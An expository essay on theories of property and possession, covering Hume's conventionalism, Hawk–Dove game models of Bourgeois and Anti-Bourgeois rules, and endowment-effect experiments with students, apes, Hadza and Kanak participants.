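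Pagano, in *Property, Possession and Knowledge*, takes the objection further. He argues that strong individuals lose little by fighting, so the threat of a fight won't stop them from taking what weaker ones have. Only the community can impose a large enough penalty, in his view, and the Hawk–Dove game would need an "Eagle" to punish aggressive Hawks. The arithmetic supports him when fighters are very unequal. With V = 4 and C = 10, an intruder who would win 80% of fights gains 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 on average by attacking an owner who resists.

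Pagano's best example is knowledge. Any number of people can possess the same idea at once without having to take it from each other, so a convention for settling fights over possession could hardly have produced patents.

For ordinary goods, Hume and Sugden can explain some of the support for owners. In *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, Sugden (2005) argues that a rule is likely to gain moral force if nearly everyone follows it and each person who follows it benefits when the people he deals with do the same. In the Hawk–Dove game, a person who respects possession averages 2 against others like himself, 3 against Doves and −1.5 against Hawks. He therefore has good reason to resent people who attack owners, but no reason to resent people who fail to defend their own things. Such resentment could provide Pagano's Eagle. But people who want a strong thief punished may not be willing to confront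 him, and the basic game has no bystanders who could.

### Whether people think of ownership as a convention

The philosophers Shaun Nichols and John Thrasher addressed the question by studying ordinary people's judgments. Earlier studies had found that people regard stealing as morally wrong, not just against the rules. *Ownership and Convention* (2022) points out that those studies told participants who owned the stolen item, so they couldn't show whether people regard the rules that determine ownership as conventional.

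Nichols and Thrasher used two standard tests, which ask whether an act would be acceptable if someone in authority, such as a teacher, allowed it, and whether it would be acceptable in a culture with a different rule. People tended to think that authority could make taking something acceptable when the story didn't mention stealing or prior ownership, but tended not to think so when it did. They also thought that authority could change ownership rules more easily than it could make hurting someone acceptable.

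But a teacher's permission didn't make it acceptable to take someone's hair or skin cells. Participants accepted some foreign rules of ownership but not others, and they rejected taking things under a new rule applied retrospectively. In another study, a foreign culture allowed people to take food from whoever had caught it. Participants tended to accept this if the food was plentiful but not if it was scarce.

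Nichols and Thrasher consider their results good evidence for a broadly Humean theory. The effect of scarcity fits Hume's view that property matters only when there isn't enough to go round. But it also suggests that a convention can't make just any rule acceptable when people badly need what they have caught. People may also be wrong about the origin of their own rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by the philosopher Tyler Burge, in which an isolated society's language is a convention even though its members believe it is the only possible language. So Hume could have been right even if Nichols and Thrasher had found that everyone regards ownership as natural.

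In *Further towards a theory of the emergence of property*, the economist Bart Wilson (2013) argues from laboratory experiments that rules of property come from people's knowledge of what is morally right, which reverses Hume's order of explanation. Hume accepted that people have natural moral feelings, but thought that these favour family and friends and so would make disputes with strangers worse. Experiments with adults can't easily distinguish between the two views, because the participants have lived with rules of property all their lives.

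### People who own nothing

Sugden accepts that a rule can be stable without being fair, and argues that conventions tend to become norms even if they favour some people arbitrarily and don't produce the greatest overall welfare. Hume makes the stronger claim that every individual gains from the rules of property.

This is doubtful if some people are always owners and others never are. Without a convention, each person averages 1.2 in either role. Under the Bourgeois rule, a person who is always the owner gets 4 and one who is always the intruder gets 0. The permanent intruder would be better off if nobody followed the rule, though he still does better to obey it than to attack owners. Hume reaches his conclusion by comparing property with the complete collapse of society, but someone with nothing might instead compare it with a different way of dividing things up.

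In *Of the transference of property by consent*, Hume concedes that his rules depend on luck and often leave people with things that don't suit them. His remedy is to let owners transfer goods by agreement. But a person without possessions has little to offer except his labour.

If he is desperate enough, he may stop obeying the rule, because for someone who is starving, losing a fight is little worse than retreating. The same is true of Grafen's animals without territories. In his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume says that extreme need suspends the rules of property, as when survivors of a shipwreck seize whatever might save them. His theory therefore predicts that respect for property will break down among people who gain nothing from it, although he discusses emergencies, not lasting poverty.

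### What would count against Hume

A rule of property with no workable alternative wouldn't be a convention in Lewis's sense. Hume comes close to saying that stable possession itself has no workable alternative, as he considered it indispensable to society. He thought that communities which tried to hold all their goods in common had abandoned the attempt once selfishness returned. If so, people can choose the details of ownership but can't do without it.

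The Yorkshire driftwood rule illustrates the difference. The villagers could just as well have let a claim lapse after three tides as after two. A rule giving every pile to the latest arrival might not have worked, since nobody would have bothered to build piles. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor treats arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely each outcome was to emerge. On her view, the two-tide limit would probably be more conventional than the gatherer's claim to the wood.

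It would also count against Hume if people respected property only where a state enforced it. The existence of property laws doesn't show this, because a law may support a rule that people would follow anyway. Sugden gives the example of British drivers. They often break the seat belt laws, and some drive drunk despite heavy penalties. Even these drivers usually keep to the left, because driving on the right would be dangerous whether or not the police were watching.

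The equivalent test for property is whether people leave things alone when no authority would punish them for taking them. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020) reports a laboratory version, in which people compete for an asset that one of them possesses. The answer may depend on the kind of property. Two stones on a pile of driftwood can be enough to stop others from taking it, but it is hard to see how people would respect a patent without courts.

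## The view that people evolved to value what they already hold

Hume thought that people leave each other's possessions alone because they have found that doing so benefits them if others do the same. Other writers, including Eswaran and Neary, think that attachment to possessions came before any rule against taking them. They argue that natural selection made people value a thing more once they hold it, so they will defend it harder than anyone else will fight to get it. Eswaran and Neary reject convention as an explanation because theft provokes rage and even violence, and they think breaking a norm is unlikely to do that. That argument seems weak, since people get furious with queue-jumpers too. Experiments on what people will accept for their possessions provide better evidence for the evolutionary view.

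### Mugs and chocolate bars

In 1990, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave a coffee mug to every other student in a class of 44. Students with a mug stated the lowest price they would accept for it, and the others stated the highest price they would pay. Mugs were assigned by seat, so the two groups should have liked them equally, and about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. No more than four did in any of the four rounds of trading. The median owner wanted $5.25, while Big Think reports that buyers would pay no more than $2.25 to $2.75. This gap between selling and buying prices is the endowment effect.

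In another version, a third group had no mug but could choose, at each price, between a mug and the money. These choosers faced the same decision as the owners, since both would go home with either a mug or cash. The median owner wanted $7.12, the median chooser $3.12 and the median buyer would pay $2.87. So most of the gap came from owners' reluctance to part with a mug rather than buyers' reluctance to spend.

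Kahneman and his colleagues explained this by loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. An owner counts selling a mug as a loss, whereas a chooser who takes the money instead has only passed up a gain.

Knetsch had already found a similar effect without using prices. Students who could choose between a mug and a chocolate bar split about evenly, but about 90% of those who were given one refused to swap it for the other. Later researchers used this design with apes and foragers because it doesn't need money.

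### Attachment as a deterrent

Gintis (2007), in *The evolution of private property*, modelled the endowment effect as respect for property in a world without courts. Econlib quotes his example of two sparrows that spent days building a nest in his garden. The nest would be just as useful to another pair. If that pair were equally strong and wanted it as much, they would have an even chance of taking it, and sparrows would have no clear reason to build nests instead of stealing them.

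Extra attachment to what one holds could break the tie. Suppose a nest adds 4 to either pair's expected offspring and losing a fight subtracts 10, but the owners act as though the nest were worth 12. Because 12 is more than 10, they will fight even an intruder that is certain to attack, so the intruder does better to leave without fighting. If the owners did have to fight, they would lose 3 offspring on average. Their attachment therefore benefits them only if intruders recognise it and seldom test it.

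But an intruder that overvalued other birds' nests would be just as frightening, and ordinary owners would do better to leave when it came. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason why selection would make birds overvalue the nests they hold rather than the nests they want. Eswaran and Neary also point out that the owner and the intruder choose the same effort in Gintis's equations, which doesn't fit the idea that owners try harder.

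Some of the behaviour Gintis cites is hard to explain by attachment alone. In one experiment, a low-ranking hamadryas baboon had a can of food for five minutes while a dominant baboon watched from the next cage, and then the experimenters let the dominant baboon in. Males never took the can from other males, but they took it from females two-thirds of the time. Dominant females took it from lower-ranking females half the time, mostly when the difference in rank was large. Any attachment a female had to the can did little to protect her from a much stronger rival.

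Gintis also cites observations of children at a day-care centre. Among both toddlers and preschoolers, a child who tried to take a toy was more likely to succeed if he had been playing with it in the previous minute. But toddlers' resistance depended mainly on who was dominant, whereas preschoolers resisted less if the other child had just had the toy. Respect for other children's claims thus seems to develop later than the urge to assert one's own, and by then adults have had plenty of time to teach it.

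### Eswaran and Neary's model

Eswaran and Neary give a reason why selection would favour the holder. In a hypothetical case, some people find a hare and others don't. A finder must work to catch the hare, and may then meet an interloper who wants a share. Both put effort into the dispute, and they divide the hare in proportion to their efforts.

Eating more of the hare improves a person's chances of surviving and reproducing, but effort reduces them. The model measures the result, called fitness, as the logarithm of the food eaten minus the effort spent. (The logarithm means that the first mouthfuls matter most.) People act on their feelings, however, and these multiply the value of the food by a number v. If v is 1, a person cares about food exactly as much as it contributes to fitness. The producer's number is v₁ and the interloper's is v₂, and each can see how much the other cares. If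 their efforts are e₁ and e₂, each does the best he can against the other when

e₁/e₂ = √(v₁/v₂).

Whoever cares more therefore tries harder and gets more of the hare.

Natural selection then adjusts v₁ and v₂. If only the dispute mattered, both would settle at two-thirds. Valuing the food at a little less than it is worth is an advantage, because the other side responds by fighting less and both waste less effort. But v₁ also determines how hard the producer works to catch the hare. A producer who cared too little would catch too little, so selection pushes v₁ up. The interloper does best by accepting a smaller share of a larger catch, so v₂ falls slightly.

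The table shows the results when the catch grows with the square root of the work put into it and an interloper always turns up. The last row is for a variant with no production, in which one person has the object first and each unit of his effort counts double.

| | Value to producer or holder | Value to interloper | Effort of producer or holder | Effort of interloper | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
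| No production, no advantage in holding | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% |
| Producer | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 54% |
| First possessor whose effort counts double | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 60% |

For the interloper, selection stops when v₂ and e₂ add up to 1, as they do in every row. The producer's two numbers add up to about 1.28, because a bigger catch makes up for some extra waste in the dispute.

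This model has only one stable outcome, which favours the producer, so it improves on the Hawk–Dove game by ruling out anything like Anti-Bourgeois. But the interloper never gives up without a fight. He fights almost as hard as the producer and gets 46% of the hare, whereas the puzzle about owners is why intruders so often leave with nothing.

The last row is a bigger problem. Eswaran and Neary say that a first possessor will put more effort into keeping a thing than a rival puts into taking it, but their equations imply the opposite. Each side's valuation v and effort e add up to 1, so the holder, who values the object more, must put in less effort. He still keeps most of it because holding it makes his effort more effective. This explanation is close to the view that owners win because they are better placed to fight, and the evolved preference adds little to it.

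The producer's advantage also depends on one feeling governing both work and defence. Eswaran and Neary show that if selection could set that feeling separately for each, a producer in a dispute would value the catch no more than an interloper would, unless holding it gave him an advantage. But they argue that work often makes a thing easier to defend, which restores the difference. The difference also returned in their numerical examples when they replaced the logarithm with a square root.

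Finally, people must be able to see how much their opponents care. Otherwise, feelings that departed from fitness would have no strategic value. Eswaran and Neary defend this assumption with evidence that expressions of anger and fear are hard to fake. In the psychologist Paul Ekman's research, fewer than a quarter of participants could produce them deliberately.

Eswaran and Neary argue that people value what they have worked for, and cite experiments in which one person divides a sum of money with a stranger. People give away about 20% of a windfall on average, but almost nothing if they earned the money themselves, and more than usual if the stranger earned it. A belief that people deserve what they earn explains all three results, but attachment to one's own earnings can't explain why people give more when the stranger earned the money.

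### Chimpanzees who won't trade

Jones and Brosnan (2008), in *A New Theory of the Endowment Effect*, proposed a different evolutionary origin that does not involve fighting. For most of history, no courts enforced bargains, so an animal that gave up its food in the hope of something better might end up with neither. Selection would then favour animals that were reluctant to trade, especially when the item they held mattered for survival.

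Brosnan and colleagues tested this in *Endowment Effects in Chimpanzees* (2007). Each chimpanzee chose between a frozen juice bar and a tube of peanut butter on one day, and on other days was given one and could swap it for the other. The chimpanzees liked the two foods about equally. Live Science reports that nearly 80% kept the peanut butter when they had it, and almost 60% kept the juice. These figures add up to nearly 140%. If possession made no difference, they should add up to about 100%, because the chimpanzees that would keep peanut butter would also swap juice for it.

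When the chimpanzees went through the same procedure with two toys, the effect was much weaker or absent, and they seem to have been rather keen to swap. Jones and Brosnan had predicted a weaker effect with toys, because losing a toy in a bad trade does an ape little harm.

A special reluctance to hand over food could account for some of the result in the chimpanzee endowment experiments, although these included checks that the animals were willing to trade. *Chimpanzee Autarky* describes chimpanzees that had learned to exchange tokens and wanted grapes. Until they had more training, they rarely offered the experimenter the popcorn they had been given, though they offered many objects from their surroundings.

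A later experiment used tools for getting food. Brosnan and Jones (2023), in *Using an evolutionary approach to improve predictive ability in the social sciences*, report that chimpanzees almost always swapped a tool when the food was missing or out of reach, but tended to keep it when they could use it at once. This shows the effect isn't limited to food. Still, a chimpanzee that can eat immediately has an obvious reason not to delay eating to swap. Kanngiesser et al. (2011), in *The limits of endowment effects in great apes*, found no effect for tools, and none in orangutans even for food.

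Brosnan and Jones also review a 2020 study of people. One group rated 24 items, from free healthcare for life to half a pound of packing peanuts, on six scales meant to capture how much each item matters for survival and reproduction. Other participants gave hypothetical buying and selling prices. The ratings predicted 52% of the variation in the size of the endowment effect. That is an impressive share, but one scale concerned an item's value, so the ratings may partly reflect what the items are worth today.

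### The Hadza

The Hadza are hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania who live in camps of about 30 people. They share most of their food and own little beyond knives, bows, arrows and clothes. Some camps near the village of Mangola had received many more tourists in the five years before the experiment, and their residents sold bows and arrows and bought goods in the village. Other camps were hard to reach, and outsiders rarely visited them.

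Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, gave each of 91 Hadza adults one of two packets of biscuits and offered to swap it for the other, then did the same with lighters. The experimenter chose at random which item each person got, so without an endowment effect people should swap half the time, whatever they prefer. They swapped 53% of the time in the isolated camps but only 25% of the time in the camps near Mangola.

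A simple inherited bias does not easily explain this difference. The two groups share their ancestry and most of their culture, and a few years of tourism are far too short for genetic change. The explanation is even harder to defend because the bias was missing in the group whose way of life is closer to that of early humans.

Apicella and colleagues thought it unlikely that people more attached to what they held had moved towards the village. Nearly everyone with a strong attachment would have had to move, and only 3.8% of social ties linked the camps near Mangola with those on the far side of the lake. Unfamiliar goods don't seem to explain the difference either, since within each region distance from the village had no clear effect on swapping. But the group near Mangola included only three camps, and the experiment can't separate the effect of buying and selling from that of seeing new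 goods or watching Westerners.

Brosnan and Jones reply that culture can affect the strength of a bias without explaining where it came from. They are right, and Apicella and colleagues themselves suggest that forager life may suppress an ancient tendency. A Hadza with two knives can expect someone to demand one of them, so growing attached to things might not be worthwhile. But Eswaran and Neary think the sense of ownership probably evolved among hunter-gatherers. If hunter-gatherer life suppresses the preference, it is hard to see how the preference could have protected people's belongings then.

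Isolated Hadza were willing to swap one packet of biscuits for another. Letting somebody take their bows would be a much bigger matter, and the result doesn't show that they would allow it.

### Is the effect produced by the experiment?

The economists Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued that the endowment effect comes from the way researchers run the experiments. In 2005 they trained participants in how the pricing method worked, let them practise and kept their answers anonymous. Owners and buyers then named similar prices for mugs. In 2007 they studied whether people would swap an object they had been given for another. An experimenter who hands somebody a mug and says "it's yours" appears to be giving a present, so trading it away would seem rude. The effect was strong when the experimenter called the object a gift, but it disappeared when participants didn't physically receive the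 object before deciding, or could see that it had been assigned at random.

One reply is that the price gap still appears with other goods. In 2011, Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden used Plott and Zeiler's procedure and again found no gap for mugs, but did find one for small gambles. So misunderstanding of the procedure can't be the whole explanation.

The Hadza experiment supplies another reply. For some participants, the experimenter put both items on the ground, tossed a coin to decide which one the person owned, and handed nothing over until the person had chosen whether to swap. Under this procedure, people near Mangola still swapped only about 23% of the time, compared with about 44% in the isolated camps. Handing over an object can't have caused that difference.

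In *How the Custom Suppresses the Endowment Effect*, Baratgin, Godin and Jamet (2022) found strong support for the idea that people treat the object as a present. They worked with the Kanak, the indigenous people of New Caledonia, who also know French manners well. Among the Kanak, a gift begins an exchange, so an offer to swap isn't rude. In each of four settings, 30 people received one object, 30 received another, and 30 more only said which they preferred.

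| Participants and setting | Objects | Kept what they were given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French, with a French experimenter | Pen or sweets | 50 of 60 |
| Kanak, with a French experimenter speaking French | Pen or sweets | 49 of 60 |
| Kanak, with a Kanak experimenter speaking a Kanak language | Pen or sweets | 30 of 60 |
| Kanak, in their own community, with a Kanak experimenter | Woven mat or fruit tree | 33 of 60 |

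The second and third rows are the most informative because they compare the same population, in the same training centre and with the same objects. The effect was large in one and absent in the other, depending on who made the offer and in what language. A fixed tendency to overvalue one's possessions would have produced the effect in both.

Baratgin and colleagues suggest that the Hadza near Mangola had learned how Westerners treat presents. This may be part of the answer, but it fits less well with the coin toss, which makes an object seem less like a present. They accept that manners can't explain the behaviour of apes, and propose that people have an older, inherited form of the effect as well as social rules that act on it. If so, the Kanak results suggest that the social rules can completely hide the inherited effect, at least for pens and sweets.

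Experience with trade can also weaken the endowment effect. The economist John List found in 2003 that experienced sports card dealers didn't show it. Markets would then have to create the effect among the Hadza and remove it among dealers. This is possible if people learn about ownership from a little contact with markets, then learn to part with their possessions after a lot of practice trading.

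### Does a high selling price mean a willingness to fight?

Even a completely reliable endowment effect would only show that people are reluctant to trade away what they have. Gintis's argument requires that they also be willing to risk injury to keep it. If Jones and Brosnan are right, an ape holds on to its food because it might be cheated in a trade, which gives it no reason to fight harder for the food than a rival would. *Fair Territory* (Carmichael and MacLeod 1998) derives the endowment effect from bargaining, in a model where people with better bargaining strategies come to dominate the population.

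Even if loss aversion explains why owners are reluctant to trade, it doesn't explain why they would fight, because an injury is a loss too. Suppose the thing is worth V = 4, an injury is a loss of C = 10, and losses feel twice as bad as equal gains feel good. An owner who leaves feels a loss of 8. If he fights a determined intruder, he has an even chance of keeping everything or of losing 14, which feels like −28, so his average is −14. He does better to leave, as he would without loss aversion, when the figures would be −4 and −7. Both options involve only losses, so doubling them doesn't change which is better.

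Loss aversion does change the intruder's calculation, because he compares a possible gain with a possible loss. He expects −8 instead of −3 from fighting a determined owner. Loss aversion would therefore protect owners by making intruders more cautious rather than by making owners braver. With V = 12, for instance, an owner would value leaving at −24 and fighting at −22, so he would fight. The intruder would expect (12 − 20)/2 = −4 from fighting, so he would leave. Without loss aversion, both would fight. When V is below C, however, the opposite rule remains stable.

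Chowdhury, Jeon and Ramalingam (2018), in *Property Rights and Loss Aversion in Contests*, tested whether holding a prize makes people compete harder for it. Pairs of students bid for a prize of 180 tokens over 25 rounds. A student's chance of winning was his bid's share of the pair's total, and both students lost what they bid. In some pairs, one student started each round with the prize and lost it if the other won.

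The amounts at stake are the same whether or not a student starts with the prize, so someone who cared only about his earnings would bid 45 either way. Chowdhury and colleagues' model assumes that holders feel losing the prize more keenly. If losses count double, it predicts that holders will bid 80 and their opponents 40. Holders actually bid 65.9 on average and their opponents 59.4, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.074), although the evidence was somewhat stronger after adjusting for earlier rounds and personal characteristics. When both students started with a prize that only the winner would keep, bids averaged 71.9, compared with 53.7 when neither started with one.

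So possession seems to make people compete a little harder, but the difference is much smaller than the two-to-one gap in mug prices. Bids of 65.9 and 59.4 would give the holder only a 53% chance of winning. The test may understate the effect, because the tokens were worth money and people seem to show little or no endowment effect for money. But most earlier studies of contests found that loss-averse people bid less, presumably because they count the bid as a loss. For the same reason, a person who asks a high price for his mug might be the first to let go of it if somebody tried to take it by force. Contests like the one in *Possession is nine tenths of the law* are a better guide to such disputes than prices are.

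## Why the opposite rule, under which intruders win, is rare

In the Hawk–Dove game, Anti-Bourgeois remains stable even if owners have a modest advantage over intruders, whether in strength, fighting position or attachment to what they hold. If chance alone had picked the rule in each species, owners should give way in about half of the species that have a rule. When Kokko and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2006, they knew of only two species in which residents systematically retreated from attacking intruders. They thought nobody could take game-theoretic models of animal contests seriously unless the models predicted this extreme rarity.

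### The reported exceptions

The better-known exception is *Oecobius civitas*, a tiny Mexican spider that J. Wesley Burgess described in 1976. These spiders live in the dark on the undersides of rocks. A disturbed spider may run into another spider's hiding place. The resident leaves without attacking and looks for a new hiding place, which may mean entering a third spider's, and so on until one of them finds an empty one.

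The spiders may not be playing Anti-Bourgeois, although their behavior looks like it. An Anti-Bourgeois intruder must be ready to fight, and when the resident leaves at once, we can't tell what the intruder would have done if the resident had stayed. The spiders might be Doves in both roles. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (Mike Mesterton-Gibbons and Eldridge Adams, *American Scientist*, 1998) adds that nobody had seen such a chain of moves in any other colonial spider.

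The other exception is the goldeye, a North American freshwater fish. Fernet and Smith reported in 1976 that captive residents retreated from intruders. A tank determines how many rivals a fish meets and how far a loser can flee, so the fish may behave differently in a river.

A third candidate, the parasitoid wasp *Goniozus legneri*, has not held up well. Females compete for the hosts that feed their young, and some observations suggested that intruders might be taking hosts from owners, as the opposite rule predicts. Bentley, Hull and colleagues (2009) re-examined these contests in *The elusive paradox*, accounting for the wasps' size and the age of the owner's brood, which affects how much the host is worth to each side. Ownership had only a weak effect on whether a wasp attacked. Size and the value of the host influenced who won, and owners generally kept their hosts, which suggests at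 most partial respect for ownership rather than the opposite rule.

Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams described conditions under which the spiders' behaviour could evolve. In their model, an animal must own a site when a period of unknown length ends to be able to breed. There are more sites than animals, but animals search at random and may find only occupied ones. The loser of a serious fight is too badly injured to keep searching. Owners win at least half of the fights, and the size of their advantage is adjustable.

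If predators kill most animals early, everyone fights, because there is little time to find a vacant site. As predation falls, searching becomes better than fighting. If owners have a large enough advantage in fights, intruders stop fighting and the population becomes Bourgeois. If the advantage is small, owners stop and the population becomes Anti-Bourgeois. The spider *O. civitas* might therefore be a species in which owners fight hardly better than intruders. Nobody knows whether this is true, because testing it would require provoking real fights, and the spider is reclusive.

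*Colonial Spiders* describes another colonial spider, which builds its webs within a shared network of permanent silk lines. Early in the evening, a spider that is building bounces up and down at any intruder, and the intruder always moves off to find a space of its own. Once every site has an owner, spiders without webs ignore the bouncing and wait at the edge of a web, where they sometimes share a large insect. Intruders in this species leave when there are vacancies, whereas in *O. civitas* the owners leave. Vacancies help to explain why neither species fights much, but not which side gives way.

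### Would endless swapping rule it out?

Maynard Smith suggested that the opposite rule, Anti-Bourgeois, would defeat itself. An animal that took over a territory would soon lose it to the next arrival, displace another owner, and then lose that territory too. Animals would spend so much time moving that they could not breed. Biologists call this the infinite regress, and it is by far the most common explanation for why Anti-Bourgeois is rare.

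The argument shows that an Anti-Bourgeois population wastes a lot of effort, but natural selection would end the waste only if individuals did better by breaking the rule. An owner that refuses to move still faces an intruder that is certain to attack. Kokko and colleagues pointed out that nobody had worked out the consequences formally. In their model, Anti-Bourgeois can still be stable even though animals breed only until another animal displaces them.

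Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2014), in *Bourgeois versus anti-Bourgeois*, tested the argument more directly. In their model, two animals that have met will meet again with a fixed probability w. Taking ownership and giving it up both have costs, and losing a fight has a further cost. In one version, the resource benefits its holder only when the series of meetings ends, and in another, after every meeting.

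A simplified version of the first case shows how swapping can undermine the rule. Suppose that the resource is worth 4 to whoever has it at the end, and that taking it and giving it up each cost 1. In an Anti-Bourgeois population, an intruder that takes the resource gets to keep it only if the two animals never meet again, which has probability 1 − w. If they do meet again, it has to hand the resource back. Each takeover is therefore worth, on average,

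4(1 − w) − 1 − w = 3 − 5w.

This is positive as long as w is below 0.6. If w is 0.8, an intruder loses 1 on average by taking over, so it would do better to leave the owner alone, and the rule breaks down. Bourgeois animals don't have this problem, because the owner keeps the resource.

The threshold depends heavily on the costs of moving. If taking and giving up the resource each cost 0.1, takeovers would stop being worthwhile only once w exceeded 0.95. If moving were free, takeovers would always be worthwhile, no matter how often the animals swapped. In the full model, too, Bourgeois can become the only stable convention once w passes thresholds that depend on these two costs. Below those thresholds, Anti-Bourgeois can survive even though it is inefficient.

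Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt also found that, when losing a fight does less harm than the resource is worth, repeated meetings can make Anti-Bourgeois stable where only universal fighting was stable before. The verbal argument would not predict this. For example, suppose that the resource is worth 12, losing a fight still subtracts 10 from an animal's payoff, taking the resource and giving it up each subtract 1, and w is 0.5.

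In a Bourgeois population, an intruder that attacks and wins becomes the owner, and the loser respects its ownership from then on. The attacker has an even chance of gaining 11 or losing 10, so it gains 0.5 on average. Intruders should therefore attack, so Bourgeois isn't stable.

In an Anti-Bourgeois population, an owner that wins a fight is less secure, because its rival will attack again if they meet. An owner that gives way loses 1, but it can take the resource back at the next meeting. Over the whole series, an owner should give way, because it can then expect 2, compared with −0.5 if it fights once and then returns to the rule. The owner would do better to fight if the two animals were certain never to meet again. The prospect of endless swapping therefore sustains the rule here, although it was supposed to destroy it.

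The infinite regress is a good explanation for neighbours that repeatedly contest the same place, when moving in and out reduces their fitness. It explains little where rivals seldom meet twice. It may not even apply to *O. civitas*, because a displaced spider goes to a different hiding place and the chain of displacements stops at the first empty one. Owners win in animals with very different ways of life, so something else must usually be involved.

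### Mistakes about who the owner is

In the models so far, both animals know which of them is the owner. In nature, an owner may leave for a while and return to find that a newcomer has settled in and regards the place as its own. Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014), in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, studied what happens if intruders sometimes believe they are owners.

Two Bourgeois animals that both think they are the owner will fight, as Gilbert's butterflies did, while two Anti-Bourgeois animals that make the same mistake will both hold back. Holding back avoids the harm of a fight, but it also lets any animal that breaks the rule take advantage.

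Suppose that V = 4 and C = 4.5, and that one intruder in ten thinks it is the owner. Without mistakes, both rules would be stable, because V is less than C. Now consider an animal in an Anti-Bourgeois population that believes itself to be the owner. It could be in either of two situations:

- It really is the owner. Its opponent attacks 90% of the time, and the animal averages 0.175 by playing Hawk and 0.2 by playing Dove, so there is little to choose between them.
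- It is a mistaken intruder. The real owner will give way to an attack, so the animal gets 4 by playing Hawk and only 2 on average by playing Dove.

An animal that thinks it is the owner can't tell which situation it is in, but the second is common enough to matter. Averaged over both, Hawk yields 0.52 and Dove 0.36, so the animal does better to fight. Anti-Bourgeois is therefore no longer stable, although Bourgeois still is.

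This works because a fight between equals does so little harm in the example. With C = 10, the same rate of mistakes would leave both rules stable.

Mesterton-Gibbons and his colleagues found that mistakes can widen the range of conditions under which Bourgeois is stable in a single contest. They also added mistakes to a game in which animals search for sites over many periods, similar to the one Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams had applied to the spider. Without mistakes, Bourgeois could evolve in that game only if owners were intrinsically more likely to win fights, but adding mistakes removed this requirement.

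Even so, *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* concludes that uncertainty about ownership doesn't seem to fully explain why Anti-Bourgeois is rare. One reason to agree is that owners also win when ownership is hardly in doubt. Kummer's second baboon, for instance, had watched the pair beforehand and left them alone. If owners won mainly because of mistakes about ownership, we would expect to find the opposite rule among animals that can easily see who was there first.

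### A small advantage for owners

The philosopher Brian Skyrms offered a more general answer in his 1996 book *Evolution of the Social Contract*. He argued that a small advantage for owners can be enough to tip a population towards Bourgeois, even if Anti-Bourgeois would also have been stable.

If owners win 55% of fights, with V = 4 and C = 10, the average payoff from a fight is −2.3 for an owner and −3.7 for an intruder. The starting population ignores ownership and plays Hawk 40% of the time.

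| Average payoff when opponents play Hawk 40% of the time | Hawk | Dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | 1.48 | 1.2 |
| Intruder | 0.92 | 1.2 |

Owners do better by fighting more often, and intruders do better by fighting less. As intruders become more cautious, owners benefit even more from fighting, and the population ends up Bourgeois. A smaller advantage for owners would push the population in the same direction, but more slowly. If the advantage were tiny and the population small, chance could still establish the opposite rule.

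The advantage is far too small to eliminate Anti-Bourgeois, but it does help Bourgeois spread. In a population with only these two rules, Bourgeois takes over if more than 43% of the animals follow it at the start, instead of the usual 50%.

This explains the rarity of the opposite rule rather well. Each species may have developed its rule separately, but if owners nearly always have some advantage, nearly all of those populations would have settled on the rule that owners win. The advantage could be warmth in one species and a good position in a burrow in another. Once a population is Bourgeois, intruders retreat because owners will fight, so the original advantage need not be what makes them retreat today.

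Kokko and colleagues found hidden advantages for owners in the assumptions of several earlier models that had seemed to produce respect for ownership without such an advantage. One model set the owner's chance of winning above one half. In another, animals made errors in a way that linked the results of fights to real fighting ability. This suggests that a small advantage for owners is hard to avoid in both models and nature.

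A small advantage for owners may not be enough to prevent the opposite rule in every way of life. In Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams's model, where animals that leave can search for vacant sites, a population that starts out fighting becomes Anti-Bourgeois unless the owners' advantage is large enough. Skyrms's argument takes V and C as fixed, so it leaves those searches out. In Kokko and colleagues' simulations, which include vacancies but give owners no built-in advantage, only 10 of 1,000 populations became Anti-Bourgeois. The advantage owners need differs between the models and seems to depend on details such as how animals search and what happens to the losers of fights.

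### When the game itself changes

The philosophers Rory Smead and Patrick Forber (2020) questioned the assumption that a population plays the same game throughout its evolution. Possession may become more important over time, for instance because animals start to build on their territories. Smead and Forber therefore studied a game whose payoffs change while behaviour is evolving.

They first asked how large an added stake for the holder would have to be to remove Anti-Bourgeois altogether. In an Anti-Bourgeois population, an owner faces an intruder that is certain to attack. With V = 4 and C = 10, it gets 0 by giving way and −3 by fighting. Now suppose that the holder gets an extra a if it stands its ground and loses a if it gives way. It should fight if

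−3 + a > 0 − a,

which means that 2a must be greater than 3. In general, 2a must exceed the gap between the payoff for losing the thing without a fight and the payoff for fighting. Here, Anti-Bourgeois disappears once a is above 1.5, while Bourgeois remains stable, since the extra stake only makes owners keener to fight and intruders still lose 3 by attacking.

The stake counts twice in this calculation, because it rewards standing firm as well as penalising retreat. That seems reasonable if an animal that fights back gains something even when it loses, such as time to get its young away. If all that matters is who ends up with the resource, counting the stake twice overstates the value of fighting. An owner that fights an equal would then gain the stake, <i>a</i>, half of the time and lose it the other half, so the stake would cancel out and fighting would still be worth −3. Giving way would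 be worth −<i>a</i>, so fighting would be better only if the stake exceeded 3. This matches the earlier result that owners that value a resource more than intruders do always fight if the difference between keeping it and losing it, here 4 + 2<i>a</i>, is greater than <i>C</i>.

A stake too small to eliminate Anti-Bourgeois can still tip a population that has no rule toward Bourgeois, because it gives owners more reason to fight than intruders have. This much is the same as Skyrms's argument. The difference is that if the stake grows past the threshold, even a population that had become Anti-Bourgeois by accident would abandon the rule.

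On this account, exceptions should survive only where possession never matters much. That may be true of *O. civitas*, if one hiding place under a rock is about as good as another.

### Hospitality and raiding

Smead and Forber also suggested that people sometimes follow the opposite rule, and gave hospitality and Mongol raiding as examples. If they are right, the rule is less rare than the animal evidence implies.

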